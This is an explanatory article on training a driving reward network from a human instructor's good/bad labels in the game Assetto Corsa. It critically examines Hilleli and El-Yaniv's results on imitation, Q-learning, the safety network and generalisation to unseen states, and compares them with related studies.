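# Learning a driving reward from a human instructor and generalising it to unseen states

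## What is a reward network, and why let a driving instructor train one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores its current situation, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Programmers often write the formula for the reward by hand. A reward network replaces that formula with a neural network, which people train with their own judgements until it can output a reward for any situation the program encounters.

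In *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) trained a reward network on a human driving instructor's judgements and used it to teach a program to steer a car in the racing game Assetto Corsa. Whether this works depends mostly on how good the network's reward estimates are in situations the instructor never judged, because driving produces far more situations than anyone can label.

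### A car keeping to its lane

Suppose a program should keep a car in the second lane from the right on a four-lane road, at a fixed speed, so that it only controls the steering. The *state* is what the program observes at one moment. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's game, it consists of two screen images taken half a second apart, because a single image does not show whether the car is drifting. The *action* is what the program does next, which here is pressing left, right or nothing. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is now usually a neural network that takes images as input and outputs actions.

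Let the reward be +1 when the car is in its lane and −1 when it is anywhere else. A program that only looked at the next reward would drive badly, since a car that is about to leave its lane is still in it and still scores +1. So reinforcement learning aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones *discounted*:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Hilleli and El-Yaniv set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. If the car is drifting to the right and the program corrects at once and stays in the lane, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. If the program does nothing, it collects three more rewards of +1 and then −1 at every later step, because the car never gets back. The return is then 2.71 − 7.29, or about −4.6. The immediate reward is +1 in both cases,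 but the later rewards differ, and from them the program can learn to correct a drift that nobody has marked as bad.

Many algorithms, including the one in the steering system, learn to estimate the return for each action in each state (its *action value*) and then take the action with the highest estimate.

### Why not write the reward by hand?

A simple formula for lane keeping could use the car's distance to the lane markings. Hilleli and El-Yaniv did not have this measurement because the game was a closed commercial program that gave them only the picture on the screen.

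A programmer with full access to a simulator has a different problem, because staying in a lane is not what anyone ultimately wants from a car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a full reward would have to weigh: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would disagree on the weights, and driving culture differs by region.

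"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely. For the nine where undiscounted return could be calculated, it compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crashing car the higher return.

The remaining two pass that test and fail a subtler one. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car may crash before each reward function favours leaving it parked, and set the results beside rough estimates for American drivers. None of the nine demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, so the comparison is unfair to it.)

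One problem is that researchers put hints about how to drive into the reward, typically a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. They clearly did this in 13 of the 19 publications. But a penalty for changing lanes also punishes the car for moving away from an erratic driver. In eight publications, researchers explained how they arrived at their reward, and in all eight they had adjusted it by hand until the trained car behaved acceptably. The car's acceptable behaviour there is weak evidence about how the same formula will work elsewhere. The survey dates from 2021 and covers published research, so it doesn't show what car companies use now.

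An instructor's labels still have some of these problems. "Good when in the second lane from the right" is a hint about how to drive, and a network that learns it perfectly will give no weight to anything else, including comfort and fuel. Labelling does remove the need to turn a judgement into a formula.

### Why not copy a good driver?

Instead of learning a reward, one could record a human driver and train a network to output the driver's action in each recorded state. Such a network is called an *imitation policy*. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes one that steered a modified Chevrolet van after about five minutes of training on a person's driving. Pomerleau noticed that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back to it. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera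 image in software to create 14 further views, as if the van stood off-centre or at an angle, and altered the steering direction to match.

Without some remedy, small errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the worst case, which two of them had proved earlier. Suppose the imitation policy errs with probability ε in the sort of state the human driver visited, and the drive takes T decisions. If errors did no lasting damage, the expected number would be Tε. But a single error can put the car somewhere the driver never went, and there the policy may err at every remaining step. Each of the T decisions then has probability ε of a first error, which may be followed by up to T more, giving a worst case of T²ε. At 20 decisions per second, a one-minute drive takes 1,200 decisions. An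 error rate of one in 10,000 then means 0.12 expected errors per minute if they stay isolated, and up to 144 if they compound. A mismatch between the states in the training data and the states met later is called *distribution shift*.

Ross and colleagues also produced the effect in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. More laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all similar and none showed how to recover from a mistake. The falls decreased when they let the half-trained policy steer, asked the expert for the right steering in the states it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this procedure, which they named DAgger, the kart no longer fell off.

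How bad the problem is in general remains unsettled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T² when the training objective is suitable, the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and the network can represent that expert exactly. People are less consistent than that, and the same paper finds that with an inconsistent expert the loss can again grow quadratically unless mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, although expert data with good coverage avoids this. The problem should be milder with three separate actions (left, right or nothing), judging by what *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection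 Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports about discrete settings.

Sometimes copying seems to work. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on 3.3 hours of recordings from the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, and reports that the network then drove for hours without a collision, even on routes outside its training data. The car was alone on the road, the network received lane positions directly from the simulator's map, and Kieto acknowledges watching these drives rather than measuring them. Still, the result is a reason to treat compounding errors as a risk rather than a certainty.

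Even with better coverage, an imitation policy can only learn to do what the driver did. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's demonstrator drove as fast as possible and ignored the lane markings, so no amount of that data would teach a car to stay in the second lane from the right.

### Judging instead of driving

A reward network takes a state and outputs a score, whereas an imitation policy takes a state and outputs an action. The two can otherwise be almost identical, and in Hilleli and El-Yaniv's system they share the same design up to the last layer. Suppose the car is half a metre over the right-hand line. An imitation policy must already have learned which key to press there. A reward network only has to score that position low and the lane high. The program then learns by trial and error that pressing left returns the car to the lane, so nobody has to demonstrate the recovery. However, the program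 makes real mistakes while it learns, and the method depends on the score being right in places the instructor may never have labelled.

Judging also asks less of the person. Most passengers can tell which lane a car is in, and plenty of them could not hold it there with two arrow keys. Hilleli and El-Yaniv built their scheme on this gap, with an instructor who cannot do the task well but can recognise when the car is doing it. (Their evidence is that the car learned lane driving although none of the recorded demonstrations contained any. They did not measure how well the instructor could have managed it.)

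Zhang and Cho (2016) make a related argument in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They train a network to predict when a steering network will stray from its reference driver, and argue that the boundary between safe and unsafe is simpler to learn than the mapping from images to steering. This is plausible for staying in lane, but less obvious for judging whether the car left a cyclist enough room, which depends on speed, wind and what the cyclist is about to do.

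In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's work, an "instruction" is a label, "good" or "bad", that a person attaches to a state, not a sentence such as "keep left". Training treats the labels as +1 and −1, and the trained network outputs a number between them. They preferred two labels to a graded scale because the instructor gives them while the car is driving, and a yes-or-no judgement is easier to keep up. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016), the first version of the work, compares the arrangement to driving lessons, in which a pupil watches the teacher, then drives while the teacher comments, and later practises alone with those comments in mind.

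People can also supply a reward through demonstrations, comparisons or language. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines it as recovering a hidden reward function from an expert's behaviour. With comparisons, a person only has to say which of two drives was better. With language, a person describes the wanted behaviour and a model turns the description into a score.

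### Three kinds of unseen state

A learned reward is often said to generalise better than copied actions. Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues (2016) make this argument in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks*, where they describe it as handling "new scenarios better". But they tested their method on the same simulated three-lane highway where the 90 demonstrations were collected, with at most two other cars ahead, and they did not compare it with an imitation policy. The strength of their evidence therefore depends on what "new" means. A state can be missing from a reward network's training data for different reasons, and success with one kind of missing state is poor evidence of success with the others.

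The mildest case is a *new frame*, another moment on a known road under a style of driving that the labels already cover. Kieto trained on the first 70 per cent of each recording and tested on the rest, and points out that this tests only unseen moments of seen routes. A reward network's *validation accuracy* is the share of held-out labelled states that it classifies as the instructor did. If those states come from the same recordings as the training states, it also measures performance only on new frames.

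A *newly reached state* is one the car reaches only after its policy changes, though it may lie on the same road. Zhang and Cho note that each policy has its own set of reachable states, and that a good driver's set is small because it excludes states likely to end in a crash. In Ross and colleagues' experiments with the game Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the training data never included the position right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there under the copied policy. Training with a reward network leads to newly reached states by design. The instructor labels what the car does under one policy, then reinforcement learning changes the policy and the car reaches different states.

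A *new scene* is a different road, or different weather or traffic. (A skid on a wet road in another town would be both a new scene and a newly reached state.) Kieto's network apparently worked in a simulated town that its recordings did not include. Pomerleau's van did worse after a smaller change. He trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along the right side, and it drove well in that direction. When he sent it back the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. He inspected the network and found that it had relied heavily on the ditch, which was now on the left. A reward network could fail in the same way by associating "good" with a guard rail that happens to run beside the labelled lane, and no number of new frames from that road would reveal the error.

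## How did the first steering system learn its reward from an instructor?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained four networks one after another. The first copied a person's driving, the second learned to score lanes from an instructor's labels, and the third learned to tell safe states from unsafe ones. The fourth then spent about four days learning to steer, with the second network supplying its reward. Whenever the third classified a state as unsafe, the first took over the steering.

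### Screenshots in, key presses out

Each network received the two screenshots that make up a state, in colour and shrunk from 1024 × 768 pixels to 192 × 144. Hilleli and El-Yaniv blacked out the speedometer so that the networks could not use it. A simple hand-written controller read the speed off the screen and held the car at 50 km/h.

The game runs only in real time, so the program could not practise faster than a person. Capturing an image, processing it and choosing a key took 70 milliseconds on average. During that time the previous key stayed pressed and the car travelled about a metre. Hilleli and El-Yaniv accepted these limits because a robot in the physical world has them too. They estimate that a program learning Atari games in an open simulator could train 100 times faster.

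Assetto Corsa makes more information available to outside programs than this set-up suggests. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) describes how programs can read the car's position, speed and acceleration through the game's plug-in interface. The paper's reward is a hand-written formula, v(1 − αd), where v is the forward speed, d is the distance from a reference path and α is a constant that sets how much the distance matters. A programmer could probably use such measurements to work out which lane the car is in without an instructor. So lane keeping in this game is best seen as a stand-in for tasks in which nobody can measure what the reward should depend on.

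### Copying two hours of driving

The demonstrator used a keyboard to race around three tracks, trying to avoid accidents but not trying to stay in a lane. Every tenth of a second, a script recorded the screen and the pressed key. Two hours of driving produced about 70,000 state-action pairs. Hilleli and El-Yaniv used 80 per cent of them for training and kept the rest for validation.

The imitation network has four convolutional layers, which detect small visual patterns anywhere in an image, and two ordinary layers on top. The last layer has three outputs, which the network converts into probabilities for "left", "right" and "no action". It is a small network: the published layer sizes imply somewhere between 90,000 and 190,000 weights, depending on how the layers treat the borders of the image. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

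L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σᵢ log P_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here θ is the network's weights, D is the set of recordings and |D| is their number. In recording i, sᵢ is the state, aᵢ is the key the person pressed, and P_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the network assigned to that key. A recording adds 0.11 to the sum if this probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. Minimising the loss therefore trains the network to match the person's choices, and penalises confident mistakes most.

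Hilleli and El-Yaniv wanted the car to learn only enough at this stage to get around a track without too much damage. They also used the network's weights to initialise both the reward network and the final steering network, because a network that has learned to steer from images must already extract something useful about where the road is.

### Scoring lanes from one hour of labels

Hilleli and El-Yaniv call their second stage *reward induction* because the network induces a general reward function from a finite set of labelled examples. The instructor watched the car drive under the imitation policy and labelled the states as they occurred. In an hour, the instructor produced about 30,000 new examples, labelled "good" when the car was in the second lane from the right and "bad" when it was anywhere else. All the examples came from Black Cat County, the only one of the three tracks with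 lane markings, according to a 2016 preprint of the same work, *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks using Strong and Weak Human Supervision*.

To build the reward network, they took the imitation network and replaced its three outputs with one. A function called the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) then squeezes that output into the range from −1 to 1. The training loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = E[(l − R_θ(s))²]

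E means the average over the labelled examples, s is a state, l is the instructor's label for it (+1 or −1) and R_θ(s) is the network's output. If the instructor labelled a state "good" (+1) and the network outputs 0.9, the error is 0.1² = 0.01. If it outputs −0.9 instead, the error is 1.9² = 3.61.

Under squared error, the network's best output for states it cannot distinguish is the average of their labels. Suppose it cannot distinguish a group of images, perhaps because the car is right on a lane marking, and the instructor labelled 70 per cent of them "good". The output with the smallest average error is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. An intermediate reward can therefore indicate uncertainty, at least for states similar to the labelled ones. The loss does not push the network towards an intermediate value for a state unlike any of them.

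The network reached 97 per cent accuracy on the validation set, a held-out fifth of the examples. Hilleli and El-Yaniv chose the version that did best on this same set, which biases the figure slightly upward. The images were also recorded only 1.4 metres apart at 50 km/h, so many held-out images would have near-copies in the training data unless the researchers separated whole stretches of driving, which they do not mention.

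### Four days of practice

With the reward network fixed, the instructor could leave. The program now had to learn by trial and error which key leads to the highest return, using an algorithm called *double deep Q-learning*. It trains a Q-network, which takes a state and outputs an action value for each of the three key choices. After each step, the program stores the state s, the action a, the reward r from the reward network and the next state s′. It then trains on samples from this memory, minimising

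L(θ) = E[(r + γ Q_old(s′, a*) − Q_θ(s, a))²]

Q_θ(s, a) is the network's current estimate of the return after action a in state s. The term r + γ Q_old(s′, a*) estimates the same return from slightly more information, because it includes the reward r the program actually received. The action a* is the one the current network rates highest in the next state s′, Q_old is an earlier copy of the network, and γ is the discount factor of 0.9.

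Suppose the car is in its lane and receives a reward of 0.9. In the next state, the current network rates "left" highest, and the earlier copy values "left" at 4.6. The target is then 0.9 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.04. If the current estimate is 4, training moves it up towards 5.04. Over many such steps, the estimates for earlier key presses come to reflect the later rewards they led to. The algorithm uses two copies of the network because a single one tends to overestimate values. The action with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high by chance.

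The imitation network outputs probabilities, but the Q-network must output action values, which here can range from −10 to 10. Hilleli and El-Yaniv therefore copied the imitation network's weights into every layer of the Q-network except the last, which they initialised randomly. At first they trained only the top two layers while the imitation policy drove, so that the Q-network's value estimates would be reasonable before it took control. Then they trained all the weights.

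The program practised for 3.5 million frames over four days, or about ten frames per second. It pressed a random key one time in twenty so that it would keep trying alternatives. Its memory held the latest 5,000 frames, or about eight minutes of driving. At this frame rate, discounting cuts the weight of a reward three seconds ahead to about 4 per cent, so the action values reflect little beyond the next 40 metres of road. That is probably enough for staying in a lane at 50 km/h, but not for a manoeuvre whose reward comes half a minute later.

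### The safety network

The lane reward is −1 both for driving in the next lane and for driving into a barrier, which is a problem during practice. Hilleli and El-Yaniv left the reward as it was and trained a third network, the *safety network*, to recognise danger. It has the same design and loss as the reward network but different labels. A person deliberately alternated between driving normally and driving on or beyond the edge of the road. States in which the car was on the road and facing the right way were labelled +1, and all others −1.

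During practice, the program compared the safety network's output with a threshold at every step. The Q-network steered while the output was above the threshold, and if it fell below, the imitation policy took control until the car was out of danger. Hilleli and El-Yaniv point out that using the imitation policy this way suited their game but may be a poor choice elsewhere. They suggest that a physical robot might instead stop and hand over to a person.

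They counted accidents under three set-ups. An accident was any change of speed between successive frames that exceeded a fixed limit. The table gives the average number of accidents per epoch of 15,000 frames, or roughly 25 minutes of driving.

| Set-up | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network starts from random weights | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
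| Q-network starts from imitation weights | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation weights and safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

At the start, the randomly initialised car had an accident about every 13 seconds. Starting from the imitation weights raised the interval to 22 seconds, and adding the safety network raised it to just over 30. The advantage of the imitation weights alone had gone by the third period, and in the last period the car that started from them did slightly worse than the randomly initialised one. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report no repeated runs, so that difference (41 versus 44.5) may be chance. The car with the safety network stayed clearly ahead, with about half as many accidents in the last period as either of the others.

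This fits part of their claim that every component is essential. Imitation clearly helped early on. Ortiz Velásquez (2025), in *Conducción autónoma basada en visión con aprendizaje por refuerzo distribuido*, an engineering thesis, found something similar in the same game: supervised human help at the beginning sped up learning on a complex track. The accident counts give less reason to think that imitation weights matter in the long run. (They do matter indirectly, because the imitation policy is also what the safety network hands control to.)

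It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement in the bottom row comes from better steering by the Q-network, because the count includes stretches in which the imitation policy was rescuing the car. Hilleli and El-Yaniv found that takeovers became less frequent as training went on, which suggests that the Q-network was getting into trouble less often. They also report that in the final epochs the car could complete tracks without accidents, with or without the safety network, provided it had started from the imitation weights. The averages do not show this because the last column covers 81 epochs.

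The safety network, like the reward network, depends on generalisation. Its labels came from a person who drove off the road on purpose, but it had to classify states produced by a half-trained program that sometimes pressed random keys. If it missed a danger, the imitation policy did not take over. If it raised a false alarm, it gave the steering to the imitation policy, which ignores lane markings and could take the car out of its lane. Even when the safety network was right, the imitation policy had to recover from positions that its demonstrator had tried to avoid. With the safety network in place, the car still crashed about every half-minute at the start, so at least one of these problems was common, but the accident counts do not show which.

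Someone could also have watched the car and intervened. An instructor who only evaluates cannot prevent a crash while a program explores, a weakness that *HAIM-DRL* (2024) identifies in earlier methods with human feedback. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022), a person supervised a program in a driving simulator and took over when necessary. The program committed far fewer safety violations during training than programs that relied on preset reward and cost functions, and it needed fewer takeovers as training went on. A person watching live probably judges danger better than a small network does, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv's training took four days, and someone would have had to supervise all of it.

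### Did a weak driver teach a better one?

Hilleli and El-Yaniv think the main strength of their scheme is that it requires little of the instructor's own driving. Her recordings contained no driving in a single lane, and two of the three tracks had no lanes, so the car must have learned to stay in a lane from the labels and the practice.

That much is convincing, but the claim that the car drove better than its instructor is less so. The evidence is that the trained car received higher rewards than the imitation policy, which averaged −0.45. The paper concedes that this comparison is not really fair, because the imitation policy was never meant to stay in a lane. Its score was also easy to beat. If most of the reward network's outputs were close to +1 or −1, an average of −0.45 means that the imitation policy was in the right lane a little over a quarter of the time, which is about what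 one would expect on a four-lane road from a driver who pays no attention to lanes. To test the stronger claim, the instructor would have had to drive in the lane herself, with the same two keys and at the same speed, and be scored by the same network.

*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later paper, compared people of different ability who guided a driving program by taking control of it. In the sections where people intervened, the average reward was −0.03 with proficient participants and −0.46 with the others. In the remaining sections, it was −0.26 and −0.49. The paper reports no significant difference between qualified and unqualified participants and concludes that the method makes no specific demands on a person's skill. That conclusion seems too strong, since the average reward was higher with proficient participants. But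 these participants were steering, and the argument for using a weak driver as an instructor is that she doesn't have to steer. A direct test would compare good and bad drivers as labellers, and they would probably do equally well at a task as simple as naming the lane.

The conference paper also requires the instructor to be able to demonstrate the task at a very basic level, because the imitation stage needs something to copy. An instructor who judges driving well but cannot drive at all could provide the labels but not the demonstrations needed for the starting policy.

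### A narrow task and a bolder preprint

The driving task was easy. The car never had to accelerate or brake, it never met another vehicle, and all the experiments used the same model of car. The program learned the lane reward and practised on the same road, Black Cat County, so any unlabelled state the car reached was still on the road where the instructor had given labels. In the previous section's terms, the reward network had to handle new frames and newly reached states but not new scenes.

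Hilleli and El-Yaniv's preprint, unlike the conference paper, includes an experiment on a new road. They trained a more general reward network, which gave a high score whenever the car was on the road and facing the right way, whatever its lane. To save labelling, they reused the recordings of the human driver as the good examples. They then used this reward to train a car on Mugello, a track absent from the training data of both the imitation network and the reward network. The average reward rose, and they describe the training as successful.

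This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the same reward network trained the car and scored its driving. If the network had given high rewards to a patch of grass at Mugello, the car could have learned to drive there and its average reward would still have risen. Hilleli and El-Yaniv state that average reward is a sound measure of driving if the learned reward reliably reflects good driving, but on a new track that assumption itself needs testing. The accident counts in the conference paper are more useful here because they are based on sudden changes in speed, not on the reward network.

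The preprint and the conference paper also differ in some technical details. The preprint reports 4 million frames and about five days of practice, while the conference paper reports 3.5 million frames and about four days. The preprint puts the delay between image and key press at 7 milliseconds, a tenth of the conference paper's figure. The largest difference is in how widely they claim the method applies. The preprint describes it as scalable "even to real-world driving". The evidence better supports the conference paper, which limits that claim to games that a player can steer with a keyboard and calls the use of the scheme on real robots a major open question.

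### An earlier robot hand

The idea of using people as judges and not as performers is older than this system. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, taught a robot hand to grasp a box by letting a person rate its attempts, and Hilleli and El-Yaniv name this as one of the two works closest to their own. The person gave each rated grasp a number between −1,000 and 1,000. A statistical model then predicted the rating of other grasps, together with a measure of its own uncertainty, and the robot requested a new rating only when that uncertainty was high enough. In three trials of 150 grasps each, the person had to rate 6, 12 and 27 of them. (The third trial needed more because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find another way to hold the box.)

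That is far fewer than 30,000 labels, though the comparison is uneven because one rating covers a whole grasp and one label covers a tenth of a second of driving. The input matters too. Daniel and colleagues gave their model a few measurements of fingertip force, which they had chosen in advance as relevant. Hilleli and El-Yaniv gave theirs about 166,000 pixel values, and it had to learn to find the lane in them. Well-chosen measurements can also make a reward easier to transfer. The robot learned to pick up a wooden pestle using only the ratings from the box, presumably because a firm grip produces similar forces on both objects. But choosing the measurements takes expert knowledge, which Hilleli and El-Yaniv wanted to do without.

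The two systems also collect the instructor's judgments at different times. Daniel and colleagues alternated between improving the robot's policy and improving the reward. They considered it obvious that ratings of the initial policy could not be enough, because that policy performs badly and would never give the reward model examples of success. Hilleli and El-Yaniv collected their labels only once, from the initial policy, and it worked. The lane task explains much of this, because a car that ignores lane markings wanders through all four lanes and reaches plenty of good states by chance. A policy that fails every grasp provides no such examples, and neither would a car that had to learn to overtake.

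Hilleli and El-Yaniv mention in the preprint that the labelling and the practice could be repeated several times, but they did each once in the reported experiments. Every reward during the four days of practice therefore came from what the network had learned in a single hour. To test how much depended on that hour of learning, they trained another reward network on only a fifth of the labels.

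## What happened when the reward network generalised badly?

The network trained on a fifth of the labels agreed with the instructor on 66 per cent of held-out states, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on all the labels. Hilleli and El-Yaniv then trained a car on each network's rewards, and the car with the full-label rewards did better. They conclude that reinforcement learning can succeed only if the learned reward correctly extends the instructor's judgement to unseen states.

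That is probably true. But the experiment mostly supports something weaker, which is that a car learns badly from a very bad reward network.

### Both cars scored by one network

Hilleli and El-Yaniv plotted the result as two curves, one for each car. Each point is a car's average reward over 30,000 frames, or about 50 minutes of driving. The full-label network scored both cars, even though one had learned from the other network. Both cars needed the same scorer because a network that gives high rewards to everything would make any car look good.

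The text gives no final scores. If the scoring network's outputs are close to +1 or −1, a car with an average reward of r spent a fraction (1 + r)/2 of its time in the lane, so an average of 0 means half the time and 0.8 means 90 per cent. The imitation policy's average of −0.45 is a useful baseline, because a car whose average stays near it has learned almost nothing about lanes.

As at Mugello, the network that scored the driving had also trained a car that it scored, and here that favours that car over the other. If two equally accurate networks made different mistakes and each trained a car, the car trained by the scoring network would tend to score higher even if both drove equally well.

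The scorer's error rate limits the size of this advantage. Each misjudged frame changes the score by 2 (from −1 to +1 or the reverse), so if the scorer is wrong on 3 per cent of frames, it can shift a car's average by at most 0.06. If one car's average shifts up and the other's down, the gap between them changes by at most 0.12, so scorer errors alone could not explain a larger gap. However, the 3 per cent comes from states the imitation policy reached, and the trained cars went to different ones, where the error rate could be higher.

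Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not report accident counts for this comparison, but these would have helped only a little, because a car can stay in the wrong lane for hours without hitting anything. The instructor could have measured how much of the time each car spent in the correct lane by labelling a sample of frames from its final drives. With 400 randomly chosen frames per car, the estimate would usually be within 5 percentage points of the true share.

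### Did the weak network know anything about lanes?

An accuracy of 66 per cent does not by itself show that the network had learned anything. That depends on how many of the labels were "good", which Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not report.

The paper's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many labels were "good". If outputs are close to +1 or −1, the imitation policy's average of −0.45 means it was in the correct lane 27.5 per cent of the time. The instructor labelled states while this same policy was driving, so perhaps 27.5 per cent of the labels were "good" and the rest "bad". A program that ignored the images and always answered "bad" would then be right 72.5 per cent of the time, more often than the weak network.

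The estimate would change little if the scoring network made a few mistakes. With an error rate of 3 per cent, the share of "bad" states would be between 69.5 and 75.5 per cent, still above 66 per cent. The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that outputs are close to +1 and −1. If the network gave −1 to bad states but only 0.5 on average to good ones, the same −0.45 would imply that the car was in the lane 37 per cent of the time, and always answering "bad" would score only 63 per cent.

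There is also reason to doubt that the weak network did worse than a constant answer. Early in training, a network that cannot yet tell lanes apart would normally output the average label, so if most labels are "bad", it would call everything "bad". If that had scored 72.5 per cent, Hilleli and El-Yaniv should have kept that version, since they chose the one with the best validation accuracy. Perhaps the labels were more balanced than the estimate suggests. The network may have learned nothing if 66 per cent of the held-out labels were "bad", but its 66 per cent accuracy would reflect some knowledge of lanes if half were "good".

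Even if we knew the label balance, we could tell little from accuracy about how useful the reward was. The table shows three imaginary networks, all tested on 1,000 frames, of which 275 are good. Each network outputs either +1 or −1. The last column is the average reward inside the lane minus the average reward outside it. The car has to learn from this difference.

| Imaginary network | Good frames called "good" | Bad frames called "good" | Accuracy | Reward difference |
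|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most good frames, with many false alarms | 80% | 39% | 66% | 0.81 |
| Calls few frames of either kind "good" | 20% | 17% | 66% | 0.07 |
| Always answers "bad" | 0% | 0% | 72.5% | 0 |

The network with the highest accuracy is useless as a reward because every action leads to the same return. The other two have the same accuracy as each other, but one rewards lane keeping more than ten times as strongly. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report only their weak network's accuracy, 66 per cent, so the network could have resembled either of these two.

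### Which fifth of the labels?

A fifth of the labels is about 6,000, or roughly ten minutes of driving. Hilleli and El-Yaniv do not say how they chose these labels, although the choice affects what the experiment tested.

If the training frames were a random sample from the whole hour, they would be about 7 metres apart on average at 50 km/h. Nearly every held-out frame would still have a close neighbour in the training data, so a fall to 66 per cent accuracy would be surprising. If the training frames came from one continuous stretch, the network may have seen the car in only some lanes, or in the right lane on only some bends. The drop would then come more from this missing coverage than from the number of labels, and labelling more of the same stretch would not help.

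Both networks learned from far fewer independent judgements than the label counts of 6,000 and 30,000, because nobody makes ten separate judgements a second. When the car stayed in one lane for five seconds, the instructor in effect made one judgement, which was recorded as 50 labels.

Poor generalisation is also only one explanation for a low validation score. The weak network classified 66 per cent of the validation frames correctly. If it classified nearly all of its training frames correctly, it had memorised them and failed to generalise. But if it scored only 66 per cent on those too, it had failed to learn the labels it was given. A training curve would distinguish the two cases, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv published one only for the full-label network.

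Memorisation is the more likely explanation. Hilleli and El-Yaniv report in their preprint that the imitation network, which has almost the same design, drove significantly better on the tracks it had trained on than on others. They attribute this to overfitting on a relatively small number of examples. That network had about 120,000, including 50,000 states that the first version of the policy reached and a person labelled with the correct keys. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also consider judging states considerably easier than choosing keys, so a reward network should need fewer examples, but this one had only 6,000, a twentieth as many.

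### One comparison on one track

Hilleli and El-Yaniv report no repeated runs. Reinforcement learning can give different results from the same set-up, because the random keys pressed early on lead the car into different situations. Chance is unlikely to explain a large gap when the weak network's reward is so poor, but it could easily affect how large the gap looks or when the curves separate.

With only two networks, the experiment also cannot show how driving improves as the reward gets better. A car might learn almost as well from a network with 85 per cent accuracy as from one with 97, because many small errors average out over a drive, or its performance might collapse below 95 per cent. Someone deciding whether to label for ten more minutes needs to know which is true. Training networks on 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the labels would have given a first answer, but each network would have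 required about four days of practice for another car.

Both cars also practised on the track where the instructor gave the labels, so the "unseen states" in Hilleli and El-Yaniv's conclusion do not include new scenes. The full-label network could have reached 97 per cent by learning to recognise the scenery beside the second lane instead of the lane markings, and its car would have done just as well.

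### Later experiments with different numbers of labels

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in Assetto Corsa. The closest later work uses Car Racing, a much simpler game that shows a small car and its track from above. The game has a built-in reward, which researchers can hide from the learner and use only for scoring, so the learner isn't scored by the same reward network that trained it.

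In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) plotted performance in this game against the number of labelled transitions, using three random seeds and a program in place of a person to supply the labels. Their method, ReQueST, generates imaginary drives that are expected to be informative, and the program labels those. They report at least twice the final performance of baselines adapted from earlier work, which is evidence that performance depends on which states are labelled as well as how many.

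In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real people. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, to use as a simulator. People then labelled moments from drives in the simulator as "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". In one condition ReQueST generated the drives, and in the other a person drove in the simulator for about five minutes. The game's hidden reward gave 10 points for each new patch of track and took away 1 for each step on the grass or kerb.

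More labels did not steadily produce better driving. ReQueST reached its highest return with 2,205 labels, but Kazantzidis and colleagues judged the version with 3,675 best overall after also considering time on the grass. With human-generated drives, the best version used 2,205. The average return was higher with human-generated drives at every number of labels, and these drives were also more varied (25.6 against 14.4 on a diversity score). This fits the suspicion that Hilleli and El-Yaniv's missing labels mattered partly because of which states they covered. The evidence is modest, since each model had ten test drives and the difference in return between the best models had a p-value of 0.06, just short of the usual standard for significance.

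People needed 1.66 seconds to give each of these labels, so 2,205 labels took about an hour. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's instructor produced 30,000 labels in the same time. At 1.66 seconds per label, labelling 400 frames from each of the two Assetto Corsa cars would have taken 22 minutes.

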